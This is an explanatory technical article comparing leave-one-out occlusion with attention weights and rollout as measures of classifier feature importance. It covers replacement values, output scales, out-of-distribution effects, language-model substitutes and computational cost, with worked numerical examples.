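# Leave-one-out occlusion and attention weights as measures of which features a classifier depends on

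## What the two scores measure

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as reviews into favourable and unfavourable or eye scans into healthy and diseased. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Training sets their millions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers why a particular input ended up in a particular class. Researchers have therefore devised methods that score each part of an input for its importance to one prediction. Leave-one-out occlusion removes a part of the input, runs the classifier again and records how much the output changes. Treating attention weights as importance scores takes less computation, because many networks already compute these weights to produce their output. The two methods can disagree about the same prediction, so it matters which one has found the parts that the classifier depends on.

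A classifier takes an input $x$ made up of features, such as the words of a review, the patches of an image or the columns of a table, and returns a score for each class, usually a probability. We write $f(x)$ for the score of one chosen class, normally the class the model predicts. The task is to give each feature of $x$ a number for this one prediction, since a word may matter a great deal in one review and hardly at all in another.

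### The leave-one-out score

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, give the definition in one line:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$, and the result is also called the occlusion score. Suppose a classifier gives the review "slow but wonderful" a probability of 0.80 of being favourable. To get a score for each word, we run the classifier three more times, leaving out a different word each time. All the probabilities are invented.

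| Word removed | What remains | Probability of "favourable" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | slow but wonderful | 0.80 | |
| slow | but wonderful | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| but | slow wonderful | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| wonderful | slow but | 0.15 | +0.65 |

The prediction depends mostly on "wonderful". "Slow" has a negative score because the classifier is surer of a favourable review without it. "But" expresses no opinion, yet removing it lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.10, presumably because "but" made the complaint before it count for less. A leave-one-out score thus measures a word's effect given the other words in the sentence.

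The three scores add up to 0.60, not to the output of 0.80, and the definition doesn't require the two to match. You and colleagues give a starker example with the function $x_1x_2x_3$ and the inputs 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24, and setting any one input to zero reduces it to zero, so each input scores 24. They use the example to illustrate an advantage of the definition. It refers only to inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores even if their internal structures differ. The definition doesn't specify what "without feature $i$" means in practice, where another value usually has to replace the missing feature, and each score requires another run of the model.

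Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published a general version of leave-one-out occlusion in 2008. It explains a single prediction of any classifier by comparing it with the prediction made without knowledge of one feature's value. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) applied the method to images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. To find out whether an image classifier locates the object or just uses its surroundings, they moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In their photograph of a car, the strongest response in one of the network's upper layers was to the lettering on the bodywork, but the output was most sensitive to the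 wheel. The part of an input that produces a strong signal inside a network can therefore differ from the part that most affects the output, and the same concern applies to attention weights.

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) is the standard early reference for text. Li and colleagues erased words, and single components of word vectors, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. (Their printed formula, taken literally, gives the opposite sign from the scores they report.) Averaged over test sentences from film reviews, "wonderful" scored 9.5 in a network that reads the sentence in both directions and 0.7 in a plain recurrent network, so the first was far more sensitive to losing the word. To find mistakes, they also collected the words with the most negative scores. The first was "revelatory",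 from a review that calls a film flat but praises one performance. Further down was "bonehead", from a rave about "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Because they scored the correct label, a negative value means the word pushed the model away from the correct answer. When the score refers to the predicted class, as in the table above, a negative value means the word counted against the prediction but other words outweighed it.

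### Procedures with similar names

Statisticians have long used "leave one out" to mean removing one example from the training data and refitting the model. This measures how much that example affects the model, but it doesn't show which parts of a new input the model responds to.

Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, is easier to confuse with occlusion, because it does remove a feature (a covariate is a column of a data table). The method comes from *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). It deletes column $j$ from the training data, fits a second model on what is left, and compares the errors of the two models on a new case with inputs $X$ and true value $Y$:

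$$\Delta_j = |Y - \hat\mu_{(-j)}(X)| - |Y - \hat\mu(X)|$$

The full model is $\hat\mu$ and the refitted one $\hat\mu_{(-j)}$. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) defines LOCO as the average rise in loss over the whole population, so it describes a feature rather than any one prediction. The 2016 paper also offers a version for single cases. Both versions refit the model, whereas occlusion does not. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) also stresses that LOCO refits the function for each feature, while other methods keep a single trained $f$.

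A refitted model can get the missing information from other columns, so LOCO measures how well the task can be done without the column, while occlusion measures how much an already trained model depends on it. The two scores can differ widely. Li and colleagues trained networks on GloVe vectors, which represent each word as a list of 50 numbers, and found that erasing the 31st number hurt performance more than erasing any other on almost every task. When they removed that number and retrained, the 26th became dominant. When they removed both and retrained again, performance did not drop. Occlusion correctly showed that the first network depended on the 31st number, and a LOCO-style comparison would correctly show that the number is hardly needed for the task.

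### The attention weight

An attention layer combines a list of vectors into one by taking a weighted average, and the attention weights are the weights in that average. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe a classifier with a single such layer, which is the easiest place to see what the numbers do. The model first turns each word into a vector. An encoder then turns these into a second list of vectors, $h_1$ to $h_T$, one for each position. In most of their models the encoder is a recurrent network that runs over the text in both directions, so $h_t$ contains information from the words around position $t$ as well as from the word itself. It is a contextualised vector. Next, the model compares each $h_t$ with a query vector (in question answering, the encoded question) and obtains a number $s_t$. The softmax function converts these numbers into positive shares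 that sum to one:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The share $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of position $t$. The model computes the weighted average $h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$ and passes it to an output layer, which produces the class scores.

If the softmax inputs for "slow but wonderful" are 1.1, 0 and 1.8, the attention weights are about 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. These weights rank the words in the same order as the sizes of their leave-one-out scores. But softmax outputs are always positive, so the weight of "slow" doesn't show that the word lowered the probability. The weight also applies to a contextualised vector, which may already contain much information from "wonderful". How that vector affects the class scores depends on the output layer, which comes after the weights and isn't used to compute them.

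Attention weights are still appealing because they need no extra computation, sum to one, and are easy to read as coloured highlights on a text. In the paper that proposed erasure for text, Li and colleagues also wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace quote this remark as the common view, which they then dispute.

### Why a transformer has no single weight per feature

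Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, stack several attention layers, each containing several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a matrix of weights, in which row $i$ holds the shares that position $i$ takes from every position. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small transformer to predict from the start of a sentence whether the coming verb should be singular or plural. It had six layers of eight heads, and it made its prediction from the final vector at an extra position added for that purpose. Each of the 48 heads has a row for that position, so every word has 48 attention weights that could each be read as its importance.

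People reduce the number of attention weights by averaging over the heads of a layer, by using only one layer (often the last), or by combining the layers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, uses "raw" for the matrix of one head in one layer, while Abnar and Zuidema use it for one layer's weights averaged over its heads. In both usages, raw weights come from a single layer and have not been traced back through the layers below.

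That omission matters because the mixing accumulates. By the upper layers, the vector at the position of a word contains something of many other words, and a weight on that position is no longer a weight on that word. In Abnar and Zuidema's examples the raw weights above the third layer were almost uniform. Their remedy, attention rollout, follows the shares back down to the input. For each layer it averages the heads into one matrix $W$ and then allows for the residual connection, a bypass that adds a layer's input to its output, by mixing in the identity matrix $I$:

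$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

It then multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first. Each entry of the product is the sum of the weights of all the paths by which a feature can reach a position, where a path's weight is the product of the shares along it.

An example with two features and two layers shows the effect. Suppose the class depends on the final vector at position 1, and in the second layer position 1 gives raw weights of 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to position 2. By these raw weights, feature 2 is four times as important as feature 1. The residual correction changes the shares to 0.6 and 0.4. In the first layer, let the corrected shares be 0.8 and 0.2 for position 1, and 0.1 and 0.9 for position 2. Combining the layers gives feature 1 a score of $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.52$ and feature 2 a score of 0.48, which reverses their order.

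Rollout is still an approximation. By convention, it splits evenly between attention and bypass, whatever the two contribute in a given network. You et al. object that it also leaves out the value vectors, which the weights average in a transformer, and the feed-forward layers that transform the result. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly uses "influence" to describe the rollout matrix, not the exact course of the network's internal vectors. Rollout also yields one map per input, whichever class is in question, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, whereas an occlusion score always refers to a particular output. Abnar and Zuidema proposed a second method, attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the greatest amount that could pass from each feature, but rollout is the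 usual choice.

### What "causal" means here

Which features a classifier depends on is a causal question, and "causal" has at least three meanings that are easy to confuse. A feature can be causal in that changing it changes the model's output. It can cause the outcome in the world, as high pressure in the eye can cause glaucoma. Or it can be what people would accept as the reason for a decision. Suppose a glaucoma classifier responds to a stamp that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner of every image. The stamp is causal only in the first sense, because it changes the output but does not cause glaucoma, and any ophthalmologist would reject it as a reason for a diagnosis.

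The dispute between occlusion and attention weights concerns only a feature's effect on the output, so from here on "causal feature" means one that affects the output. A feature can be altered without being removed. Abnar and Zuidema, for example, reversed a decision of their verb model by changing "article" to "articles". An importance score is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model uses. Jain and Wallace apply the term to explanations that indicate why a model made its prediction. A heatmap that highlights just the words a human reader would pick may be convincing but unfaithful, and a faithful heatmap for the imaginary glaucoma classifier would highlight the stamp.

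Feng, Lau and Thakoor (2026), in *Where to Predict in Retinal OCT?*, make this distinction for their own occlusion maps. They studied classifiers that detect glaucoma from cross-sectional scans of the retina. They removed one encoded image patch at a time from the average that represents a slice and recorded the change in the glaucoma score. A positive value means that removal lowers the score. They describe the result as sensitivity to this specific intervention, distinct from both pixel occlusion and an attention map, and add that a response to removal does not establish a clinically causal region. Their examples came from correctly classified cases, but even there, a strong response near the retina is evidence about the classifier and does not show what causes glaucoma.

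## How a feature is removed and which output is read

The definition $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$ leaves three choices open: what the classifier receives in place of feature $i$, which scale we read its output on, and how much of the input counts as one feature. Two researchers can therefore get different occlusion scores, sometimes with opposite signs, for the same word in the same sentence and with the same model.

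*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the results. Occlusion specifies only how to summarise the results, so the researcher still has to choose how to remove a feature and which behaviour to examine. Before making either choice, the researcher has to decide how large a feature is, since that determines what is removed.

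### Replacement values

Most classifiers need a value for every feature, so a removed feature has to be replaced with something. Text is a partial exception, because we can delete a word and close the gap, although this shifts the position of every later word. To keep the length constant, researchers replace the word with a zero vector, a token that stands for unknown words, or the mask token, which marks a blank that language models such as BERT are trained to fill in. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) added an option for transformers, which is to leave the word in the text but block attention to it, so that no other position can use its vector. The usual replacements in images are black or grey pixels or a blurred copy of the region, and in tables the column's average.

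Covert and colleagues propose that removing a feature should make the classifier give the same output for any two inputs that differ only in that feature. Blurring part of an image fails this test because the blurred patch still depends on the original pixels, and a large smooth object such as a mountain remains visible. Replacing the feature with a fixed value passes, but the value is rarely neutral. In a column of Celsius temperatures, zero means freezing weather, and the average of a yes-or-no column coded as 1 and 0 may be 0.4, a value that no case has.

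A different approach is to try many values and average the outputs:

$$f(x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{\setminus i})\; f(x_{\setminus i}, v)$$

Here $v$ runs over the values that feature $i$ could take, $f(x_{\setminus i}, v)$ is the output with $v$ in its place, and $p(v \mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the probability of $v$ given the rest of the input. A version that is easier to compute draws $v$ from the whole data set and ignores the rest of the input. In a table of patients, this can produce records of pregnant men, which the conditional version avoids. Covert and colleagues argue that taking the conditional average is the only way to remove a feature that is consistent with the axioms of probability. If $f(x)$ is the true probability of a class given all the features, the formula gives exactly the probability of that class given all the features except $i$. The score then measures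 how much we learn about the class from feature $i$ when we already know the others.

For text, a language model can supply the probabilities of the replacement words. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) and *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) both proposed this, with BERT as the language model. Suppose that for "slow but wonderful", which the classifier again gives a 0.80 probability of being favourable, the language model expects "steady" in the last place with probability 0.6, "boring" with 0.3 and "wonderful" with 0.1. If the classifier returns 0.65, 0.05 and 0.80 for the three versions, their weighted average is 0.485, and "wonderful" scores 0.80 − 0.485 = 0.315. Deleting the word gave it a score of 0.65, and always replacing it with "boring" would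 give 0.75.

Real models show similar disagreement. Harbecke and Alt trained or reused classifiers built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, for three tasks and correlated their averaged scores with those from deletion, sentence by sentence. The mean correlation was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The correlations were slightly lower when the unknown-word token was used instead of deletion. The low correlation for grammar is to be expected, since deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, which is what the classifier is trained to detect.

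In their example "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", from a negative review, the two methods score "forced" differently. Deletion gives it little importance, presumably because the remaining words are negative enough. The averaging method gives it a high score, because BERT often suggests words such as "warm" and "beautiful", and with these the classifier's probability that the review is positive is close to 1. Any method that uses substitutes compares the original word with particular alternatives, rather than with a gap as deletion does, so the high score depends as much on the strength of "beautiful" as on that of "forced".

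### Probability, logit or distance

A neural classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the difference between the logits equals the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so when a classifier is already almost certain, even a large change in log-odds barely changes the probability. The following invented cases show how much the two measures can differ.

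| Probability before and after removal | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 to 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 4.62 |
| 0.60 to 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 to 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 4.61 | 4.62 |

In the top row, removing the feature lowers the odds from 9,999:1 to 99:1. This change is a tenth as large as the one in the middle row when measured in probability, but eleven times as large when measured in log-odds. Log-probability, which Li and colleagues used in their erasure experiments, doesn't solve the problem because it magnifies changes near 0 but not near 1.

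The appropriate scale depends on the question. A fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.99 can be ignored when asking whether a decision was close to changing, but not when asking how much evidence a word supplied. Harbecke and Alt use probabilities, while Kim and colleagues use log-odds, so their scores for the same sentence are not comparable even though both average over replacement words predicted by BERT.

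For a single input in a two-class problem, the three scales put the features' signed scores in the same order, because all the features share the same $f(x)$. The order can change if we rank the scores by absolute value. Suppose the classifier starts at 0.90, and removing one word lowers this to 0.80 while removing another raises it to 0.99. The first word has the larger effect on the probability (0.10 against 0.09), but the second has the larger effect on the log-odds (2.40 against 0.81). The scale also affects any average over many inputs, since the inputs with the most confident predictions contribute almost nothing on the probability scale.

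With more than two classes, a raw logit read alone can mislead. If removing a feature lowers every class's logit by 2, the feature scores 2 even though no probability has changed. The feature would score 0 if the change in log-odds were used instead.

Some studies drop the sign and measure the distance between the two sets of class probabilities. A common choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. With two classes, it equals the size of the change in probability, so in the earlier example "slow" scores 0.15 and "but" scores 0.10. This distance suits comparisons with attention weights, which are also never negative, but it doesn't show that "slow" counted against the prediction.

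### Tokens, words, sentences and patches

Besides words and patches, *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) counts whole sentences and single pixels as possible features. Language models also use tokens, which may be only parts of words. If a tokeniser splits "wonderful" into "wonder" and "ful", removing either token leaves a fragment from which the model can often guess the rest. Removing both together gives a score for the whole word.

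To score a larger unit, such as a phrase, we have to remove all of it at once, because we can't add up the scores of its parts. Suppose a classifier's probability that a text is favourable is 0.75 for "not bad", 0.05 for "bad", 0.40 for "not" and 0.50 for an empty text. Removing "not" lowers the probability by 0.70 and removing "bad" lowers it by 0.35, but removing both lowers it by only 0.25.

Larger units also matter in long texts, where removing one word rarely changes the output much. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted single tokens from the inputs of three BERT classifiers. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points on film reviews of about 20 tokens, but by only 1.1 points on reading-comprehension passages of about 300. Removing whole sentences from long texts has larger effects but does not show which words produced them. The same trade-off applies to the size of the square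 used to cover part of an image.

The score also depends on the stage at which we remove a feature. Covering a patch of pixels changes everything the network computes from them. With the glaucoma classifiers described earlier, we could instead drop the patch's vector after encoding. But if the encoder mixes information between patches, the neighbouring vectors still contain some of what the dropped patch showed, so the score will underestimate the pixels' effect.

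### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to occlusion is that removing a feature leaves an input unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because evidence is missing or because the input is strange. Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that treats every ungrammatical sentence as negative. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but deleting almost any word would turn the rating negative, so almost every word would look important. Deleting words from a negative review would not change the rating, so no word would look important. The scores would reflect the model's response to bad grammar and provide little information about which words express an opinion.

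Kim and colleagues' classifier assigned the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, the probability fell to 0.890. They argue that networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, which makes unimportant features look important.

Unfamiliar inputs can also have the opposite effect. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word for as long as the model kept its prediction. They shortened questions about a text, questions about a picture, and the second sentence in pairs whose relationship the model judges. To save time, they estimated importance from gradients, and they report that this selected the same words for removal as measuring importance by actual deletion. The procedure usually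 left one or two words. One question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues tested people on the reduced inputs, using 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. Human accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 76% to 41%, and the human score on questions about texts fell from 81 to 32. People had no consistent preference between the reduced inputs and versions with randomly deleted words. Feng and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident about inputs on which they should give no answer.

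That finding applies most directly to removing many words in sequence, and less to occlusion, which removes one. But removing even one word can cause the same problem. In a question about where the Broncos, an American football team, practised before the Super Bowl, the first word removed was "Broncos". Without it nobody could tell which team the question was about, yet the model gave the same answer with the same confidence. A leave-one-out score would correctly be low here, since the model's output doesn't depend on the word. Feng and colleagues see this as a fault of the model, not of the score. They also found that the scores are unstable. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed one supposedly unimportant word.

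Removing a feature can leave a strange input, which can make the score too high, as with the comma, or too low, when the model stays confident whatever we remove, so no single correction would fix both errors.

Hase and colleagues question the usual form of the objection. They point out that, for a given trained model, the output clearly changed because we replaced a feature. The problem is that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's reaction to an input it never saw in training depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. Their example is a classifier trained on single words. If we replace the word with a mask token, every score includes the model's output for the mask token alone. The training data did not determine that output, so part of every score is arbitrary.

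Under the definition of a causal feature used here, an occlusion score accurately measures the effect of one intervention on one model. It is harder to justify treating the score as a general measure of how much the model relies on the feature.

### Training the model with missing features

One remedy is to make missing features familiar. Hase and colleagues first measured the problem. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on film reviews and sentence pairs, with ten random seeds for each, and removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens by five methods. Because every method removed the same tokens, they attributed differences in accuracy to the way of removing them. Blocked attention and the mask token did best. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on film reviews, and an average over sampled substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than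 the best method. (Accuracy is an imperfect measure of strangeness in this last case, because a plausible substitute can contain evidence for the wrong class.)

They then trained BERT on two copies of each example with the same label, one intact and one with only 5% to 50% of its tokens. Accuracy on intact inputs fell by 0.7 points on average over six data sets. Accuracy on inputs with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

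Hase and colleagues used random search to find the tokens whose removal most lowered a model's confidence in its answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage. Confidence fell by 55.8 points in ordinary models and by 31.6 in models also trained on texts with tokens removed. The researchers take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the first figure. But a model that is often given only a tenth of a text may also learn to rely on more words, so some of the gap could reflect a real difference in how much the models depend on the removed tokens.

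A more basic limit is that the method produces a new model, so it can't explain the predictions of one already in use. It also suits leave-one-out scores less well than tests that remove many tokens, because none of the training copies is missing exactly one word. Someone who plans to compute occlusion scores could add copies with one word removed.

### Substitutes from a language model

The other remedy doesn't change the classifier but makes the altered input more natural, by averaging over replacements suggested by a language model. In the comma example, replacing the comma with "not" would lower the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so it contributes about 0.001 to the score on the probability scale. Kim and colleagues report that across 500 explanations, neutral words had an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 when they replaced words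 with the padding token. They also replaced up to 20% of the words in a sentence with words drawn from BERT, starting with the highest-scoring. The classifier's confidence fell fastest when they used the scores from their own method.

Pham and colleagues repeated this test and got the same result, but objected that both the method and the test use BERT to replace words. When they deleted the words instead, the ranking reversed. The rankings are based on the area under the curve of the model's confidence, and a lower area means the scores found more influential words.

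| Data | Way of removing words in the test | Scores from deletion | Scores from BERT substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | deletion | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Film reviews | BERT replacement | 0.507 | 0.492 |
| Sentence pairs | deletion | 0.251 | 0.391 |
| Sentence pairs | BERT replacement | 0.333 | 0.282 |

Each method scores higher when the test removes words the same way the method does, so neither result shows which is more faithful. In tests that retrain the classifier after removal, the two mostly scored about the same. On most measures, deletion agreed better with the words people highlighted, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

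Pham and colleagues' more serious criticism concerns predictable words. The sum over substitutes includes the original word. If the language model gives that word probability $q$, and $\bar f$ is the average output over all the other candidates, the formula becomes

$$f(x) - \big[q f(x) + (1-q)\bar f\,\big] = (1-q)\big(f(x) - \bar f\,\big)$$

In a sentence about people who "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT predicts "hot" with probability 0.9997. The score of "hot" is then at most 0.0003, however strongly the classifier responds to the word. BERT's top prediction was the original word for 49% of words in film reviews, 59% in sentence pairs and 65% in reading-comprehension passages. When BERT predicted the word correctly, its average probability was between 0.81 and 0.86, which would limit a typical score to 0.19 or less.

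Strictly, this limit applies only to Harbecke and Alt's version, which uses probabilities. Pham and colleagues present it as a flaw of Kim's method, but it does not always apply to Kim's log-odds. If the classifier's output is 0.9999 and every other candidate would reduce it to zero, "hot" still scores 2.0 on Kim's base-2 scale. The evidence against Kim's version is experimental. Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers, which should greatly change a faithful explanation. On film reviews, 71% of the scores from deletion changed sign, compared with 62% of those from substitutes, and the average change in size was 0.46 for deletion and 0.31 for substitutes. In their balloon example, the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three such randomisations.

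Leaving the original word out of the average doesn't help much. The other candidates for "hot" have almost no probability, so we would again be testing the classifier on implausible text.

Whether a near-zero score for "hot" is an error depends on what we want to know. A reader who has seen "air balloons" learns almost nothing from "hot", and the conditional average correctly reports this. But the classifier may still depend on the word, and for the question of which features it depends on, the low score is misleading. (Deletion can also miss such words if other words supply the same evidence.)

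Deleting one word may also do less damage than the objection implies. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points when they deleted a token and by 0 to 5 points when BERT replaced it. It fell by 16 to 26 points with LIME, an explanation method that removes about half the words at a time. For LIME, natural substitutes brought a small but consistent improvement in the retraining tests. But accuracy changes only when the predicted label changes, and in the comma example confidence shifted noticeably while the label stayed the same. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out problems with single-word deletion, but it gives no reason to prefer language-model substitutes when we remove one word at a time.

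### Changing a property step by step

A third approach uses image-editing models to alter something in a picture without covering it. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, give such a model a text instruction, for example to darken an animal's fur. They increase the strength of the edit in small steps and record the classifier's output at each one. Their score is the average size of the change in output per step. To check that it isn't just noise, they compare it with scores from 10,000 random reorderings of the same outputs.

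The experimenters tested the method on three classifiers that tell cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary pictures, one only on dark cats and light dogs, and one only on light cats and dark dogs. The two biased models scored 93% to 94% on pictures that matched their bias and below 50% on pictures with the opposite bias, so the experimenters knew that both relied on fur colour. In their example, changing the fur colour flipped the predictions of both biased models but not that of the ordinary one, and changing the background's brightness flipped none. These flips separated the models more clearly than the method's scores did. Fur colour scored 0.0110 and 0.0109 in the biased models, only slightly above the 0.0099 in the ordinary one.

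Changing a property in steps can reveal effects that comparing two inputs would miss. Penzel and Denzler imagine an age classifier and a young person whose brown hair turns grey and then white. The predicted age might rise with the grey and fall again with the white, since some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown with white would suggest that hair colour has little effect. However, the experimenter has to name the property in advance, whereas occlusion can search a whole image for regions that matter. The editing model may also change more than instructed, although anyone can inspect the edited pictures. Like sampled substitutes, these edits measure a feature's effect relative to particular alternatives.

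### What to state with an occlusion score

The name of a replacement value can be ambiguous. Kim and colleagues call their baseline "zero erasure", where zero is the number of the padding token in BERT's vocabulary. Hase and colleagues use a vector of zeros, which is a different input. Scores also depend on how many replacement words are averaged over. Kim and colleagues used all words with a likelihood above 0.00001, and Pham and colleagues used the ten likeliest. The two versions led to the same conclusions on average, but their scores for individual sentences had a mean correlation of only 0.72.

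To reproduce a set of scores, a reader needs to know the exact model, its tokeniser or patch size, the replacement value, and the stage at which that value is inserted. For a sliding square, the reader also needs the distance between positions. For an average over substitutes, the reader needs to know which model or data supplied them, the number or likelihood cut-off, and whether the original value was among them. The report should also state which class's score was read, whether that class was the predicted or the correct one, the scale, the base of any logarithm, how signs were treated, and whether the model was trained on inputs with missing features.

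A report can state how features were removed and which output was read in a sentence or two, such as "Each score is the fall in the natural log-odds of the predicted class when the mask token replaces every token of a word. The classifier saw no mask tokens during fine-tuning." If a second replacement value gives a different ranking, the report should include both rankings, because the importance of those features then depends on the replacement.

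## What it costs to compute

Occlusion runs the classifier once on the full input and once more for each feature, with that feature removed, then computes each score by subtraction. Each run from input to output is a forward pass, so an input with $n$ features needs $n + 1$ forward passes. As *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) points out, occlusion is easy to implement and works on any network because it uses only the outputs. This includes commercial services that outsiders can query but not inspect. The service must return class scores, because a label alone only shows whether removing a feature changed the decision.

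The occlusion runs are independent, so we can process many altered inputs together in a batch or divide them among machines. Batching makes better use of the hardware but doesn't reduce the number of operations. *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations* (Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou, 2019) reports that batching alone sped up occlusion on image classifiers by less than a factor of two.

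### The arithmetic for a small text classifier

A forward pass takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter and token. (The rule ignores the work of comparing positions with each other, which is small for short texts.) For a classifier with 110 million parameters, about the size of the smaller original BERT, and a text of 512 tokens, one pass takes

$$2 \times 110{,}000{,}000 \times 512 \approx 113 \text{ billion operations.}$$

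Scoring every token takes 513 passes, or about 58 trillion operations. For all the estimates here, we assume a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, which would finish in 0.6 seconds. Doubling the length of the text doubles the number of passes and the operations per pass, so the total quadruples. Scoring 20 sentences instead of 512 tokens takes only 21 passes, and testing a single suspicious feature takes two.

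The table compares this with other ways of scoring the same 512 tokens.

| Method | Forward passes, or equivalent | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 | 0.11 |
| Gradient | about 3 | 0.34 |
| Occlusion, one replacement value | 513 | 58 |
| Occlusion, ten substitutes per token | 5,121 | 577 |
| Shapley values, 100 sampled orders | 51,102 | 5,756 |

A gradient needs one forward and one backward pass, and a backward pass usually takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Relevance propagation and learned combinations of attention weights can also stand in for occlusion with similarly little compute, though the combinations must be trained first. The row for ten substitutes doesn't count the language model runs needed to propose them.

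Shapley values take the most computation because they average a feature's contribution over all orders in which features can be added to the input. Even 20 features form about a million subsets, so researchers usually sample some of the orders. For each sampled order, they start from an empty input and add the features one at a time. This takes $n - 1$ new runs, since all orders share the empty and the full input. The method takes a hundred times as much computation as occlusion, but it also shows how a feature affects the output when many others are missing.

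### Getting the attention weights out

Getting attention weights takes a single pass only if the software returns them, and fast software often doesn't. Modern transformers usually run on fused kernels, programs that combine several steps of the attention calculation to avoid moving large matrices in and out of memory. The best known, from *FlashAttention* (2022), computes the weights in blocks, uses each block to update the output and then discards it. *OrigaMI* (2026), which describes a system for running language models together with interpretability tools, notes that the complete weights therefore never exist in memory. According to *Learning how to Forget* (2026), the fast kernels its authors knew of don't even return the total weight each position receives, although these totals take up less space than the attention output.

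For a short text, we can switch to an ordinary attention routine. With 12 layers of 12 heads, 512 tokens produce about 38 million weights, which take up 75 megabytes at two bytes each. With 100,000 tokens, the matrix of a single head has 10 billion weights and takes up 20 gigabytes. *OrigaMI* uses a modified kernel that exports only the weights above a chosen threshold. Since the weights in each row sum to one, no more than 100 per row can exceed 0.01. The exported weights are enough to find the largest ones, but attention rollout multiplies entire matrices, so leaving out thousands of small weights could change its result.

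### Repeatability and rounding

Occlusion with a fixed replacement value is deterministic if we switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Sampled Shapley values and occlusion scores averaged over sampled replacement values vary between runs unless we fix the random seed.

Small differences can still appear because computers round, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition, and a different batch size or input length can change that order. These differences rarely matter for a prediction, but they can matter for an occlusion score, which is the difference between two outputs that may be almost equal. The precision of the stored outputs also matters. Between 0.5 and 1, the 16-bit number format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of about 0.0039, so software that stores probabilities in this format rounds 0.900 and 0.899 to the same number. The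 steps are about 0.0005 in float16, another 16-bit format, and far smaller in 32-bit numbers.

We can find out which scores are too small to trust by running the unchanged input several times, in batches with different other inputs. Any variation in the output comes from the arithmetic, so there is no point in ranking scores no larger than this variation.

### AttriBoT: four savings for language models

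Each pass through a large language model takes a lot of computation, and the inputs are often long. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces the computation needed for occlusion in models that answer questions about documents. The features are sentences or paragraphs of the document. The model first produces an answer through a series of classifications, each selecting the next token. Parts of the document are then removed, and the log-probability of that original answer is measured again.

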